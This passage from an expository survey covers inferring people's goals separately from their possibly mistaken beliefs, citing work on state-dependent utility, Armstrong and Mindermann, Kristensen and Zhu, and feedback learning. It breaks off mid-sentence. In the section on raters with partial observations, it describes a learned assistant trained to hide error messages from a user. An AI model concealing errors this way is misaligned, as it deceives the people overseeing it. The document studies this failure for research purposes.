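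The misreading can be large. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and who privately gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovery. An insurer offers a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way concludes that she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovery. But she values extra money much more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Her maximum premium fits her real belief only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when he stays paralysed. An employer who used the 90 per cent estimate to decide whether to renew his contract, for example, would be badly misled.

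Paying people to state their beliefs accurately has the same problem, because each possible answer is then a bet. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) works through a common scheme in which the penalty grows with the squared distance between the stated probability and what happens. Under this scheme, the wife would do best to report 90 per cent, an answer that depends on how much she would value the payment in each future as well as on how likely she thinks each one is. Tsakas argues that this makes it hard to interpret the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' election forecasts. They may believe different things, or their stake in the result may be affecting their answers.

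Savage had assumed the problem away for convenience, but he conceded to Aumann that it was serious and added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted by Tsakas). The assumption is least plausible for the harms that safety decisions are about. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) argues that treating consequences as the same in every state makes no sense when there is a risk of death or serious injury. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler rebuilt part of Savage's theory, letting utility depend on the event. Their probabilities were no longer unique, so they had to give an economic reason for selecting one set.

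Baccelli rejects the usual view that the problem affects every model of belief equally and that choices can reveal beliefs only when people have some influence over which state occurs. Under certain assumptions, the problem affects people less if they depart from expected utility, for example by holding a range of probabilities instead of a single one. That is mildly good news for a learner, since real people do depart from expected utility. But Baccelli describes the problem as more complex than theorists had thought, and no less embarrassing.

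An older response is that the distinction doesn't matter, because every belief that fits a person's choices, paired with matching values, predicts the same future choices. That is good enough for a shop forecasting sales of gas valves, but not for an assistant meant to correct mistakes, which has to replace q with p while keeping the person's values. In the gas example, with a true chance of 1 in 100,000, the corrected value of the valve is £0.10 on one reading of the £10 and £10 on the other.

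### When the person's reasoning is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the person does what is best, or nearly best, given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) also drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and only one possible holding would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to gain Bob's affection by letting him take the pot, and judges from his confidence that he will. The two explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win, yet both lead her to call.

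In their general setting, a learner knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The learner tries to split this policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's beliefs, biases and limits of reasoning. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce that person's policy.

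Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal unless we limit how confused people can be. For example, a householder who buys locks might want to be burgled, if their planner turns every goal into buying locks.

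A learner in this position can't rely on a cautious policy either. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the learner does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Three of the fitting pairs are easy to build for anyone, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

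- The person wants nothing and acts by rote. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Each act they perform earns 1 and every other act 0, and the planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything they do. Each act they perform earns −1 and every other act 0, and the planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward.

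Any planner and reward function thought to describe the householder correctly can also be reversed together without changing the policy. The reversed reward function has a minus sign in front, so the householder now wants the opposite of everything. The reversed planner flips the sign of any reward function it is given, then plans as the original did. The two minus signs cancel, so the policy stays the same. In this description, the householder wants to be burgled but plans as if trying to avoid it.

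### Would a preference for simple explanations help?

Nobody believes these descriptions, and scientists often deal with implausible explanations that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in that program.

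Preferring simpler pairs of planner and reward function arguably doesn't help. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits generates the policy, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a brief instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever this policy does", so its program is close to the shortest possible. The reversed pair's program is only two minus signs longer than the original's, so simplicity is hardly a reason to choose one over the other.

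The remaining step is to argue that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, needs a longer program. That program would have to record how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The program would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. Even if the extra detail took only 10 bits, the prior would make a degenerate pair about 1,000 times as probable as the reasonable one.

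Some of these results are more secure than others. The first theorem is beyond dispute, though trivial. The claims about the degenerate and reversed pairs hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "reasonable" if the length these operations add is intuitively low enough. They conjecture that reasonable pairs are more complex, citing qualitative evidence such as disagreement between cultures about why people act as they do. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot rule out the reversed pair, because it is as simple as the reasonable pair.

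They also argue against some proposed repairs. The degenerate pairs still have low complexity when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because each degenerate pair already has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex rules out those three pairs, but a learner could balance the parts by dividing situations into two groups and explaining one group by rote behaviour and the other by a love of whatever the person does.

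A more interesting proposal is to treat biases as sensible uses of limited thinking time. One example is the theory that people concentrate on imagining extreme outcomes, which would give a learner a principled guess about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this approach could work in theory, but they object that it looks extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is certainly false. The second objection is weaker against a theory of a single error, such as the one about extreme outcomes, than against a theory of everything people do.

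### How far does the argument reach?

The theorem allows any planner, including ones that are implausible as descriptions of a human mind. A learner that considers only people who maximise expected value under some belief can discard the rote and perverse descriptions. It can't discard the person who loves doing exactly what they do, since that person is perfectly rational. To exclude that description, it has to restrict the reward function too, for example by assuming that householders value the results of buying a lock and not the act of buying one. Ann and Ben are both still possible under these two restrictions. The older problem of state-dependent utility is therefore the more serious obstacle for probability errors, because it remains after a learner has made the assumptions that almost everyone would accept.

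The rescaling behind that problem is more limited than the theorem because, like the q/p distortion, it can't turn a harm into a benefit within a state. A reversed goal like Alice's needs a reversed belief about who will win, and an observer could rule that out by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such observations would settle the matter in practice, but point out that they rely on further assumptions, such as that Alice believes what she sees.

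The theorem also allows only a person's policy as data. That policy includes their answers to questions, so asking people what they believe doesn't provide a new kind of data. A learner that takes the answers as sincere has added an assumption about how speech relates to belief. Information about how the person reaches a decision would go beyond the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour. Reading the program would show which method Alice was using, provided that the variable called "chance of winning" really stood for that, but nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

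Paul Christiano made a similar point less formally in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposed that a learner had unlimited computing power and complete data on what a person would do in any situation, and argued that it would still be hard to work out what the person wants. The learner could easily copy the person, but to do better than the person it would need a model of human error to separate the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour. Predicting the behaviour more accurately doesn't supply that model, because the most accurate prediction includes the mistakes.

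People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" are claims about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't establish them, but they let a learner prefer one explanation that fits the behaviour over another. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts alone.

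A normative assumption can be as simple as "householders don't want to be burgled". The usual assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities is also normative, so a learner that sets q equal to p has already made one, and the evidence on human judgement gives good reason to think it false. The practical question is which normative assumptions are closest to the truth, and which are strong enough, perhaps with other kinds of data, to separate beliefs from goals.

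### Is dread an error or a value?

Suppose a householder will pay up to £10 a year for the gas valve, and a learner knows that the true chance of a leak is 1 in 100,000. Explosions are rare and vivid, so the availability heuristic may have inflated the householder's estimate of that chance. The householder may also dread dying in an explosion more than dying in other ways. At least four explanations fit the payment.

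| Explanation | Probability or weight used | Harm of an explosion | What the valve is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated belief | 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | 10p |
| Strong aversion to this harm | 1 in 100,000 | £1,000,000 | £10 |
| Known chance, given too much weight | About 0.0075 | About £1,340 | About 1p |
| Fear that spoils daily life | 1 in 100,000 | £10,000, plus £9.90 a year for relief from fear | £10 while the fear lasts |

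The third row uses Prelec's weighting formula with gamma at 0.65, which turns a chance of 1 in 100,000 into a weight about 750 times as large. This figure is only a rough guide, because the experiments behind the formula rarely involve chances that small. Even so, it shows that a householder who knows the true chance and still pays £10 need not have a strong aversion.

A helpful assistant would respond differently to each explanation. If the householder's belief is wrong, the assistant would provide the correct figure and not buy the valve. If the householder has a strong aversion, the assistant should buy the valve. If the problem is fear, the valve is worth the money only when nothing cheaper relieves the fear, and an honest explanation of the risk might relieve it.

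Watching more purchases won't help the learner choose between the first two explanations, because both predict every purchase equally well and so, by Bayes' rule, their relative odds never change. Suppose the valve costs £5 a year. Buying it wastes £4.90 if the belief is wrong, and refusing it forgoes a net benefit of £5 if the aversion is real. The learner should therefore buy if it gives the aversion a probability above about 49 per cent. Its decision will depend on the odds it started with, which are a normative assumption.

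There is a good case for treating some dread as a value. Decision theory doesn't require two kinds of death to be equally bad, and preferring one to the other isn't a mistake about probability. A learner that always attributes heavy spending on a rare harm to a false belief would overrule people who know the odds and have made up their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann note a worse consequence of such reasoning, which is that a system that serves people's preferences but regards their choices as irrational can gain by taking those choices away.

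The case for treating dread as an error is strongest when spending follows what people happen to remember. If a householder's payments rise after an explosion in the news and fall as the memory fades, the more natural explanation is that their estimate of the risk changed, not their view of how bad an explosion would be. This assumes that basic values are more stable than beliefs, which seems reasonable for a harm like this, though fear can also rise and fall with the news.

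Asking the householder which explanation is right would help, but people's views of their own rationality can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known pair of gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect the values people report. If someone calls their fear of gas silly in one conversation and sensible in the next, a learning system has to choose between the two answers.

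Rare catastrophes are also where a learner is most likely to know neither p nor q. Baccelli observes that insurers have few statistics on such events, and that the few they have are usually a poor guide to what their customers believe. A learner that knows neither value can't be sure that 1 in 1,000 is an overestimate, let alone that the householder holds that belief.

A weak assumption can still be useful when the distortion is large. Behaviour based on the 1978 students' estimates would make a death from botulism look about 5,400 times as bad as one from heart disease, which hardly anyone would accept as a value. If the learner assumes only that no way of dying is more than 10 times as bad as another, then misjudged or misweighted probabilities must account for a factor of at least 540, and dread for at most a factor of 10. For the gas valve, where the harm is £10,000 under one explanation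 and £1,000,000 under the other, the learner would need a much more precise assumption about how bad an explosion can reasonably be.

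## Which extra assumptions or data make beliefs and goals separable?

If a learner's only data is that a householder will pay up to £50 for a lock, it has one equation, q × harm = £50, and two unknowns, the believed probability q and the harm. A second equation can come from bets, from records of what happened, or from an assumption, such as that a piece of news changes what people believe but not what they value.

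### Bets with known stakes

Suppose a householder keeps family photographs in a cellar that might flood. The photographs have no market price, so nobody can look up how bad it would be to lose them. The householder will pay up to £40 to store them elsewhere for a year. A researcher then offers a choice between £2 for certain and a ticket that pays £100 if the cellar floods that year, and the householder finds the two equally attractive. This gives

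q × £100 = £2, so q = 0.02

0.02 × harm = £40, so harm = £2,000

The householder values a year's storage for the photographs 20 times as much as a ticket that pays £100 if there is a flood. The same belief about the chance of a flood affects both values, so losing the photographs must be 20 times as bad as missing out on £100, which makes the harm £2,000. The learner needs the true chance of a flood only to work out what the storage is really worth, which is £4 if the chance is 0.002. Without the ticket, a learner that assumed the householder knew the true chance would infer a harm of £20,000.

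All of this assumes that £100 is worth the same to the householder whether or not the cellar floods, which choices alone can't confirm. It also assumes that people treat bets like their other decisions. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) raise a related worry that people asked to choose between loss or reward functions may find them hard to compare in the abstract, which could bias their answers.

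Attitudes to risk can distort the result too. Suppose the householder values a prize of £x at x^0.88, so each extra pound of winnings counts for slightly less than the one before, but values the £40 for storage at 40. If q is 0.02, the ticket is worth only £1.17 to them, and the learner would infer a belief of 0.0117 and a harm of about £3,400. To avoid this, the researcher can replace the guaranteed payment with a second ticket, which pays the same £100 if a ball drawn from a bag of balls numbered 1 to 1,000 is numbered n or lower. If the householder is indifferent between the tickets when n is 20, then q is 0.02 however they value £100, because both tickets have the same prize.

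When people weight probabilities, a better measurement of their beliefs can give a worse estimate of their goals unless the learner also models the weighting. With gamma at 0.65 in Prelec's formula, a 2 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.088, so this householder would pay £8.83 for the flood ticket and £177 for storage. A learner that used the ticket price would infer a belief of 0.088 instead of 0.02, but it would still get the right harm of £2,000, because the same weight affects both prices and cancels out. If it used the numbered balls instead, it would get the right belief but then divide £177 by 0.02 and infer a harm of about £8,800. Even the ticket price gives the right harm only if people weight the chances of gains and losses in the same way.

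Availability causes trouble because the belief can change between the two answers. The learner then gets

inferred harm = (q when paying / q when betting) × true harm

Suppose the householder rented the storage in a week when floods were in the news, when they put the chance of a flood at 10 per cent and were willing to pay £200. If they price the ticket months later as if the chance were 2 per cent, the learner would infer a harm of £10,000. If instead the householder had never thought about floods until the researcher mentioned them, they would have paid nothing for storage, and the learner would infer that they don't mind losing the photographs.

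Asking about the ticket and the storage in the same conversation would help, since both answers would probably reflect the same belief. But this doesn't help a learner interpret decisions people made earlier, in other circumstances. Very small chances are also hard to measure with bets. The £100 ticket is worth 20p at a chance of 0.002 and 2p at 0.0002, and few people would think carefully about the difference.

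### Changes that affect only the stakes or only the belief

Sometimes ordinary life supplies something like a bet. Suppose a householder will pay up to £50 for a lock, then takes out insurance that pays £600 after a burglary, and will now pay only £20. If the policy didn't change their belief,

q × L = £50

q × (L − £600) = £20

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives q × £600 = £30, so q is 0.05 and the harm, L, is £1,000. The learner found both values without knowing p or conducting an interview.

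This requires what economists call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that something observable, here the insurance, affects one of the unknowns and not the other. The assumption would fail if buying a policy made burglary come to mind more easily, or if the learner compared insured people with uninsured people and the insured ones were already more worried.

The opposite restriction uses something that changes the belief but not the harm. Suppose the householder would pay £50 for a lock just after a burglary next door and £20 a year later. If burglary seemed equally bad on both occasions, the believed probability fell by a factor of 2.5. To calculate the two probabilities themselves, the learner also needs one occasion when the belief was accurate. If the householder would pay £10 just after reading that the chance is 1 per cent, and believed the figure, the harm is £1,000 and the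 earlier beliefs were 5 and 2 per cent.

This approach suits the availability heuristic, because vivid events change how likely people think an event is. But a burglary next door can also teach someone how upsetting burglary is, which changes how bad they expect a burglary to be. People may also read an accurate figure without believing it.

Economists care about separating beliefs from goals because they use inferred preferences to predict responses to untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of cutting Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been high for so long that past data offered little guidance. Standard models of competition avoid the problem by assuming that each firm does the best it can given what its rivals will really do. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes this as the usual framework and treats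 firms with biased beliefs as an extension.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) studied firms that misjudge their rivals. Their exclusion restriction relies on a variable that affects a rival's profits but influences the firm's choices only by changing what it expects the rival to do. To recover the firm's beliefs in full, they combine this restriction with knowledge of those beliefs at a few points. An, Hu and Xiao (2021) studied decision-makers with wrong beliefs about how the world will change. According to *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026), An, Hu and Xiao's method can recover both preferences and beliefs if the exclusion restrictions hold and choices vary enough.

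Kristensen and Zhu themselves study people who can spend effort to learn about their options before choosing. In this theory, called rational inattention, a person who gathers information optimally chooses option j with probability

P(choose j) = P0(j) × exp(v(j)/λ) / sum over all options k of P0(k) × exp(v(k)/λ)

Here v(j) is the actual payoff of option j, and λ is the cost of information. P0(j) is the overall chance that the person will choose j, calculated from their beliefs before they investigate. If P0 is the same for every option, this is the Boltzmann-rational model with beta equal to 1/λ.

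Suppose the cliff path is worth −14 to the courier and the valley path −30, λ is 10, and fear of falling puts P0 for the cliff path at 10 per cent. The courier then takes the cliff path 35 per cent of the time. A learner that leaves out P0 would infer that the cliff path is 6 points worse than the valley path, although it is 16 points better.

Kristensen and Zhu prove that researchers can recover the systematic part of people's payoffs without knowing their initial beliefs, if the data vary enough. They divide each payoff into a part the person knows, such as a price, and an uncertain part. They then make another exclusion restriction, that the known part doesn't affect beliefs about the uncertain part. If the researcher can observe all the ways people differ, the researcher can recover their initial beliefs too. Otherwise, the researcher must also assume that these beliefs aren't too far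 from the true probabilities.

That last condition is a serious limitation for availability. People's memories differ, researchers can rarely observe them, and the resulting beliefs can be badly wrong. The model also allows for a person never choosing an option because it seemed so unpromising from the start. Researchers can then learn very little about payoffs or beliefs from the person's choices.

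### Uncertain decisions and recorded outcomes

Decisions under uncertainty can reveal more about people's goals than decisions with an obvious answer. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. With losses scaled to sum to 1, needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. If the chance of a heart attack is x, treating has an expected loss of c × (1 − x) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c) × x. The doctor should therefore treat whenever x is at least c.

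A learner that knows x for each patient can find c from the value of x at which the doctor starts to treat. If every patient clearly was or wasn't having a heart attack, any value of c between 0 and 1 would lead to the same decisions, so the learner could not find c. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to 1/(d × ε), where ε is the desired margin of error and d measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving ε takes about twice as many decisions, whereas estimating an ordinary average would take four times as many.

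But their analysis generally assumes that both the doctor and the learner know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor considers a missed heart attack 4 times as bad as needless treatment, so c is 0.2. After a memorable case, the doctor overestimates the odds of a heart attack threefold. The doctor then treats patients whose true chance of a heart attack is as low as 7.7 per cent, and the learner infers that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 12 times as bad as needless treatment.

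Laidlaw and Russell allow for some mistakes. Their doctor might ignore part of the patient's record, and under certain conditions a learner can still recover c. But they assume that such a doctor uses the best rule available without the ignored information. A doctor influenced by one vivid case doesn't fit that assumption. Uncertain decisions are the most informative about goals in their setting, but false beliefs can also distort these decisions.

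Records of outcomes can show whether a belief was accurate. In an example that follows *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018), an employer hires more often from one group of applicants than another, although records show that half of the people hired from each group succeed. The employer may wrongly expect the favoured group to do better, or may simply prefer to employ its members. Hiring rates alone can't separate these two explanations.

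Varying the options a person chooses between can help separate beliefs from goals. Suppose an employment agency offers the employer either a £100 refund if a new worker from the favoured group fails or a £50 bonus if the worker succeeds. Let q be the employer's estimate of the probability that the worker succeeds. If the employer finds the offers equally attractive, then (1 − q) × 100 = q × 50, so q is two-thirds, which is higher than the true probability of one half. If q were one half for both groups, the employer's beliefs would be accurate and the difference in hiring would have to come from preferences.

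Duraj proves more generally that, given data on outcomes and enough variation in the available options, an analyst can test whether a person's beliefs are correct and identify the errors without assuming what caused them. This works even if the person's tastes and beliefs both vary at random. However, the value of a prize must not depend on what else happens, and the person's private information must not depend on which options are offered. The availability heuristic may well break the second condition, since an offer of a refund for failed hires could bring failures to mind.

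Most records don't contain such variation in options. Ashesh Rambachan has developed tests for prediction mistakes in existing records and applied them to judges' bail decisions in New York City. To see the basic idea, suppose 30 per cent of the defendants a judge releases from one group miss their court date, while only 10 per cent of those the judge detains from another group would have missed theirs. A judge who predicted correctly and minded every missed date equally would not release the first set of defendants and detain the second, however strict or lenient the judge was.

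The judge might mind missed court dates more in one group of defendants than in another, so the test needs an exclusion restriction. The analyst has to compare groups that differ in risk but not in how much the judge minds them missing court dates. The analyst also can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, the analyst can learn something about this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

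Such a test could catch a judge who overestimates the risk from anyone who resembles a defendant in a notorious case. It would miss a judge who overestimates every defendant's odds of absconding threefold, because the ranking of defendants would stay the same and the judge would just look strict.

### Feedback on unfinished clips

People who compare clips of a robot's behaviour see some of the consequences of its actions, which gives a learner more to work with than actions alone. Marklund and Van Roy use this in their model of how people score a clip:

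score = sum of rewards within the clip + V(final state)

V is what the person expects the rest of the story to be worth, accurately or not. The score that includes V is called the bootstrapped return. Without V, it is the partial return, which the summed-reward model uses.

Suppose two clips show a courier reaching the same bridge, one after 5 minutes and the other after 8. The scores are −5 + V(bridge) and −8 + V(bridge). V(bridge) cancels, so the learner can infer the penalty for three minutes of walking whatever the rater believes about the cliff ahead. It can then infer V from clips that end in different places. A rater who puts the chance of a slip at 20 per cent values standing at the start of the cliff path at −50, and one who puts it at 2 per cent values it at −14. Both give the same reward for a minute of walking, so the learner stores the difference in V, which it can ignore when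 it plans.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They therefore chose differently between short clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when V varied more between places, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place.

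They also prove, more generally, that if a reward function and a V together reproduce all of someone's preferences between clips, then that reward function ranks complete futures as the person would. This holds even if the person's beliefs about how each clip continues are wrong, provided that the person judges each clip by imagining a continuation and expects the effect of any clip to fade in the long run. The second condition is less plausible when a clip shows death or permanent injury.

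Rare harms are a problem even when the theorem's conditions hold, because some clips have to show the harm. If no clip shows a slip, the penalty for slipping affects the comparisons only through V, which at the start of the cliff path is −10 − q × penalty. The belief and the goal are then inseparable again. A harm with a 2 per cent chance would appear in few ordinary clips, so engineers would need to stage or simulate slips for raters to watch.

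It is also unclear whether people score clips this way. If raters instead judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of what they wrongly believe is best, the bootstrapped-return model learns the wrong reward. The evidence for Knox and colleagues' regret model makes this a serious possibility. Staying with the summed-reward model isn't safer, because if raters do look ahead, the rewards it infers depend on which clips the engineer showed, even when the raters' expectations are accurate.

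### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues asked how much a learner could infer from raters who can't see everything, if it knew each rater's belief exactly. In their software example, the user's log looks the same after a successful installation whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose the user thinks these two possibilities are equally likely and gives the log a value of 6. The learner then knows only that

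0.5 × value with messages on + 0.5 × value with messages off = 6

Values of 6 and 6, 12 and 0, or 0 and 12 all fit the ratings. A learner that chose the last pair would train the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes to the inferred values that leave every rating the same and that some reward function could produce. Some problems have no ambiguity because other observations determine the values.

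In four simulated cases, they compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounted for the user's belief. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong behaviour in all four. The belief-aware version led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory showed that ambiguity remained. In the fourth case, ambiguity led the assistant to hide errors even though the learner knew exactly what the user believed.

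A learner would rarely know a person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred values. But availability errors can be large, so this result offers little reassurance in cases like that of the students who overestimated deaths from botulism about 190-fold.

Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes beliefs as lists of features that a person thinks are present. In one of its examples, a reviewer misses a security flaw in some code. Suppose the reviewer rates this code 4 because it seems valid, and rates another valid program −2 after noticing a flaw in it. A learner that knows what the reviewer noticed can work out that validity is worth 4 and a flaw −6, so the first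 program is really worth −2. Without the second program, the ratings would contain no information about flaws, and the learner might even infer that flaws are good.

Engineers don't have a list of the concepts a reviewer uses, so the paper gives conditions under which a substitute belief model is good enough. A substitute "covers" the true model if, for any values the reviewer might hold, it can reproduce both the reviewer's ratings and the real worth of every program. The main theorem is that if a substitute covers the true model and the ratings leave only one possible answer about each program's worth, that answer is correct.

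For example, suppose the reviewer thinks only in terms of "security flaws", each worth −6, while the learner distinguishes leaked passwords from unchecked inputs. The learner's model covers the reviewer's because it can assign −6 to both kinds of flaw. If the reviewer notices one leaked password in one program and one unchecked input in another, and lowers each program's rating by 6, the learner can infer both values without being told that the reviewer treats the two kinds as the same. It will then correctly value a program with two leaked passwords and one unchecked input at 18 points less than a flawless one. If the reviewer had never noticed an unchecked input, the learner could not determine its value without assuming that both kinds were equally bad.

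The substitute can use different concepts, but it must still describe the reviewer's beliefs correctly. Suppose the reviewer, after a widely reported leak, believes a program contains three leaked passwords when it contains one, and lowers the rating by 18. A learner that assumes the reviewer saw one will infer that each leaked password is worth −18. Its model doesn't cover the true one, because no single value for a leaked password can match both the rating and the program's real worth. Covering therefore solves the availability problem only if the learner already has a good account of what people overestimate.

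Nobody has yet shown that engineers can build a covering model for real people. The paper proposes adapting a large pretrained AI model into one, drawing on research that translates such models' internal states into concepts people can interpret, but it describes the proposal as preliminary. The theory also assumes that people can give exact numerical ratings, and it covers comparisons only in a special case.

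The table shows which probabilities a learner must have or assume before it can use each route to infer a goal. A learner with the right goal still needs p to make good decisions under uncertainty.

| Route | Probability needed to infer the goal | How availability can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Bets with known stakes | Neither, because the bet reveals q | The bet brings the event to mind and changes q |
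| A known change in the stakes, such as insurance | Neither | The change also affects how easily the event comes to mind |
| A change in belief, plus one accurate belief | Both, on one occasion when q equals p | The vivid event also changes how bad the harm seems |
| Rational inattention | Neither for the systematic part of the payoffs | Known features of an option, such as its price, also change beliefs about the rest |
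| Decisions under uncertainty | Both, because the method assumes q equals p | Any false belief distorts the inferred goal |
| Recorded outcomes with varied options | Neither in advance, because outcomes reveal p and choices reveal q | The options on offer affect what people remember |
| Recorded outcomes without varied options | p, estimated from the records; the test detects errors but doesn't fully determine the goal | Overestimating every risk alike looks like strictness |
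| Comparisons of unfinished clips | Neither | The clips never show the rare harm |
| Feedback from partial observations | q | The assumed belief is far from the real one |
| Covering belief models | q, though the model may use different concepts | The model leaves out what people overestimate |

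## How well do methods work that infer the belief and the goal together?

Machine-learning researchers have mostly looked for methods that work without a specially arranged bet or a convenient insurance policy. They model a person as having a reward function and possibly false beliefs, then search by computer for the combination that best explains the person's behaviour. The search can't add information that the data lack, so its success depends on what other information or assumptions the researchers build in.

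### The procedure

Most of these methods repeat four steps:

1. Propose a reward function and a belief about the dynamics.
2. Work out how a person with that reward and that belief would behave. This usually means applying the Boltzmann formula to expected values calculated from the believed probabilities.
3. Calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that such a person would produce the recorded behaviour.
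4. Adjust the reward and the belief to favour combinations with a higher likelihood, and repeat.

A Bayesian learner also starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each combination before it sees any behaviour. Its updated probability, the posterior, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

P(reward, belief | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, belief) × P(reward, belief)

Suppose a learner has a record of 10 of the courier's walks, one by the cliff path and nine by the valley path. The learner is given that beta is 0.1 and that the courier loses 1 point per minute of walking. It allows for two possible penalties for slipping and two beliefs the courier might hold about the chance of a slip.

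| Penalty for a slip | Believed chance of a slip | Value of the cliff path to the courier | Chance of taking it on each walk | Probability of one cliff walk in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | −14 | 83% | About 1 in a million |
| 200 | 20% | −50 | 12% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 2% | −50 | 12% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 20% | −410 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The 10 walks practically rule out the first and last combinations. The courier either overestimates the chance of a slip or minds slipping much more than the learner might expect, but not both. The two remaining combinations make the walks equally likely, so the learner can choose between them only by its prior.

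Suppose the learner initially gives the 2,000-point penalty a 10 per cent chance and the false belief a 30 per cent chance, and treats the two as independent. The prior for a 200-point penalty with a false belief is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the prior for a 2,000-point penalty with an accurate belief is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. After the 10 walks, the learner gives the false belief a probability of 0.27 / 0.34, or 79 per cent. A second learner that initially gives the false belief a 1 per cent chance ends up at 8 per cent. Ten thousand more walks would leave both figures almost unchanged.

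The two learners would also give different advice. If the true chance of a slip is 2 per cent, the cliff path is worth −14 with the smaller penalty and −50 with the larger one. Each learner averages these two values, weighted by the probability it assigns to each penalty. The first learner gets about −21 and recommends the cliff path over the valley path, which is worth −30. The second gets −47 and recommends the valley path.

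### Relying on priors

Evans and colleagues built a model of this kind for people with false beliefs and a weakness for immediate rewards. The model describes a simulated person by how much they like each restaurant in a small grid, how likely they think each one is to be open, how random their choices are, and how steeply they discount the future (k). A reward delayed by d steps counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so the person may set out for a vegetarian café but give in to temptation at a donut shop on the way. The researchers gave every setting within fixed limits the same prior probability and scored a grid of combinations of these settings.

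In one episode, a person takes a long route past a noodle shop, which is closed, and eats at the vegetarian café. They may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or they may have taken the long route to avoid the donuts on the shorter one. The model keeps both explanations and computes how its conclusions about the person's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles. If they weren't, the episode gives no information about how much they like them.

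Evans and colleagues then asked 40 people to explain the walk past the noodle shop and 31 to explain another episode, in which someone ended up eating donuts. In both cases, the model's three most plausible types of explanation matched people's, and false beliefs and simple preferences scored higher than temptation. Another 50 people watched someone choose the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that this person really preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants (margin of error 7 points) thought so too. A model without temptation would have inferred a preference for donuts.

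These comparisons show that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not that they are correct, because Evans and colleagues made up the episodes and there were no real beliefs to check. Human judges are also a doubtful standard for availability errors, because judges who overestimate the risk of burglary themselves won't notice when a householder does.

Gong and Zhang applied the procedure to ratings of a robot. They assume that a user first imagines the best way for the robot to behave, given what the user wants and how the user thinks the robot's actions work. The rating is then

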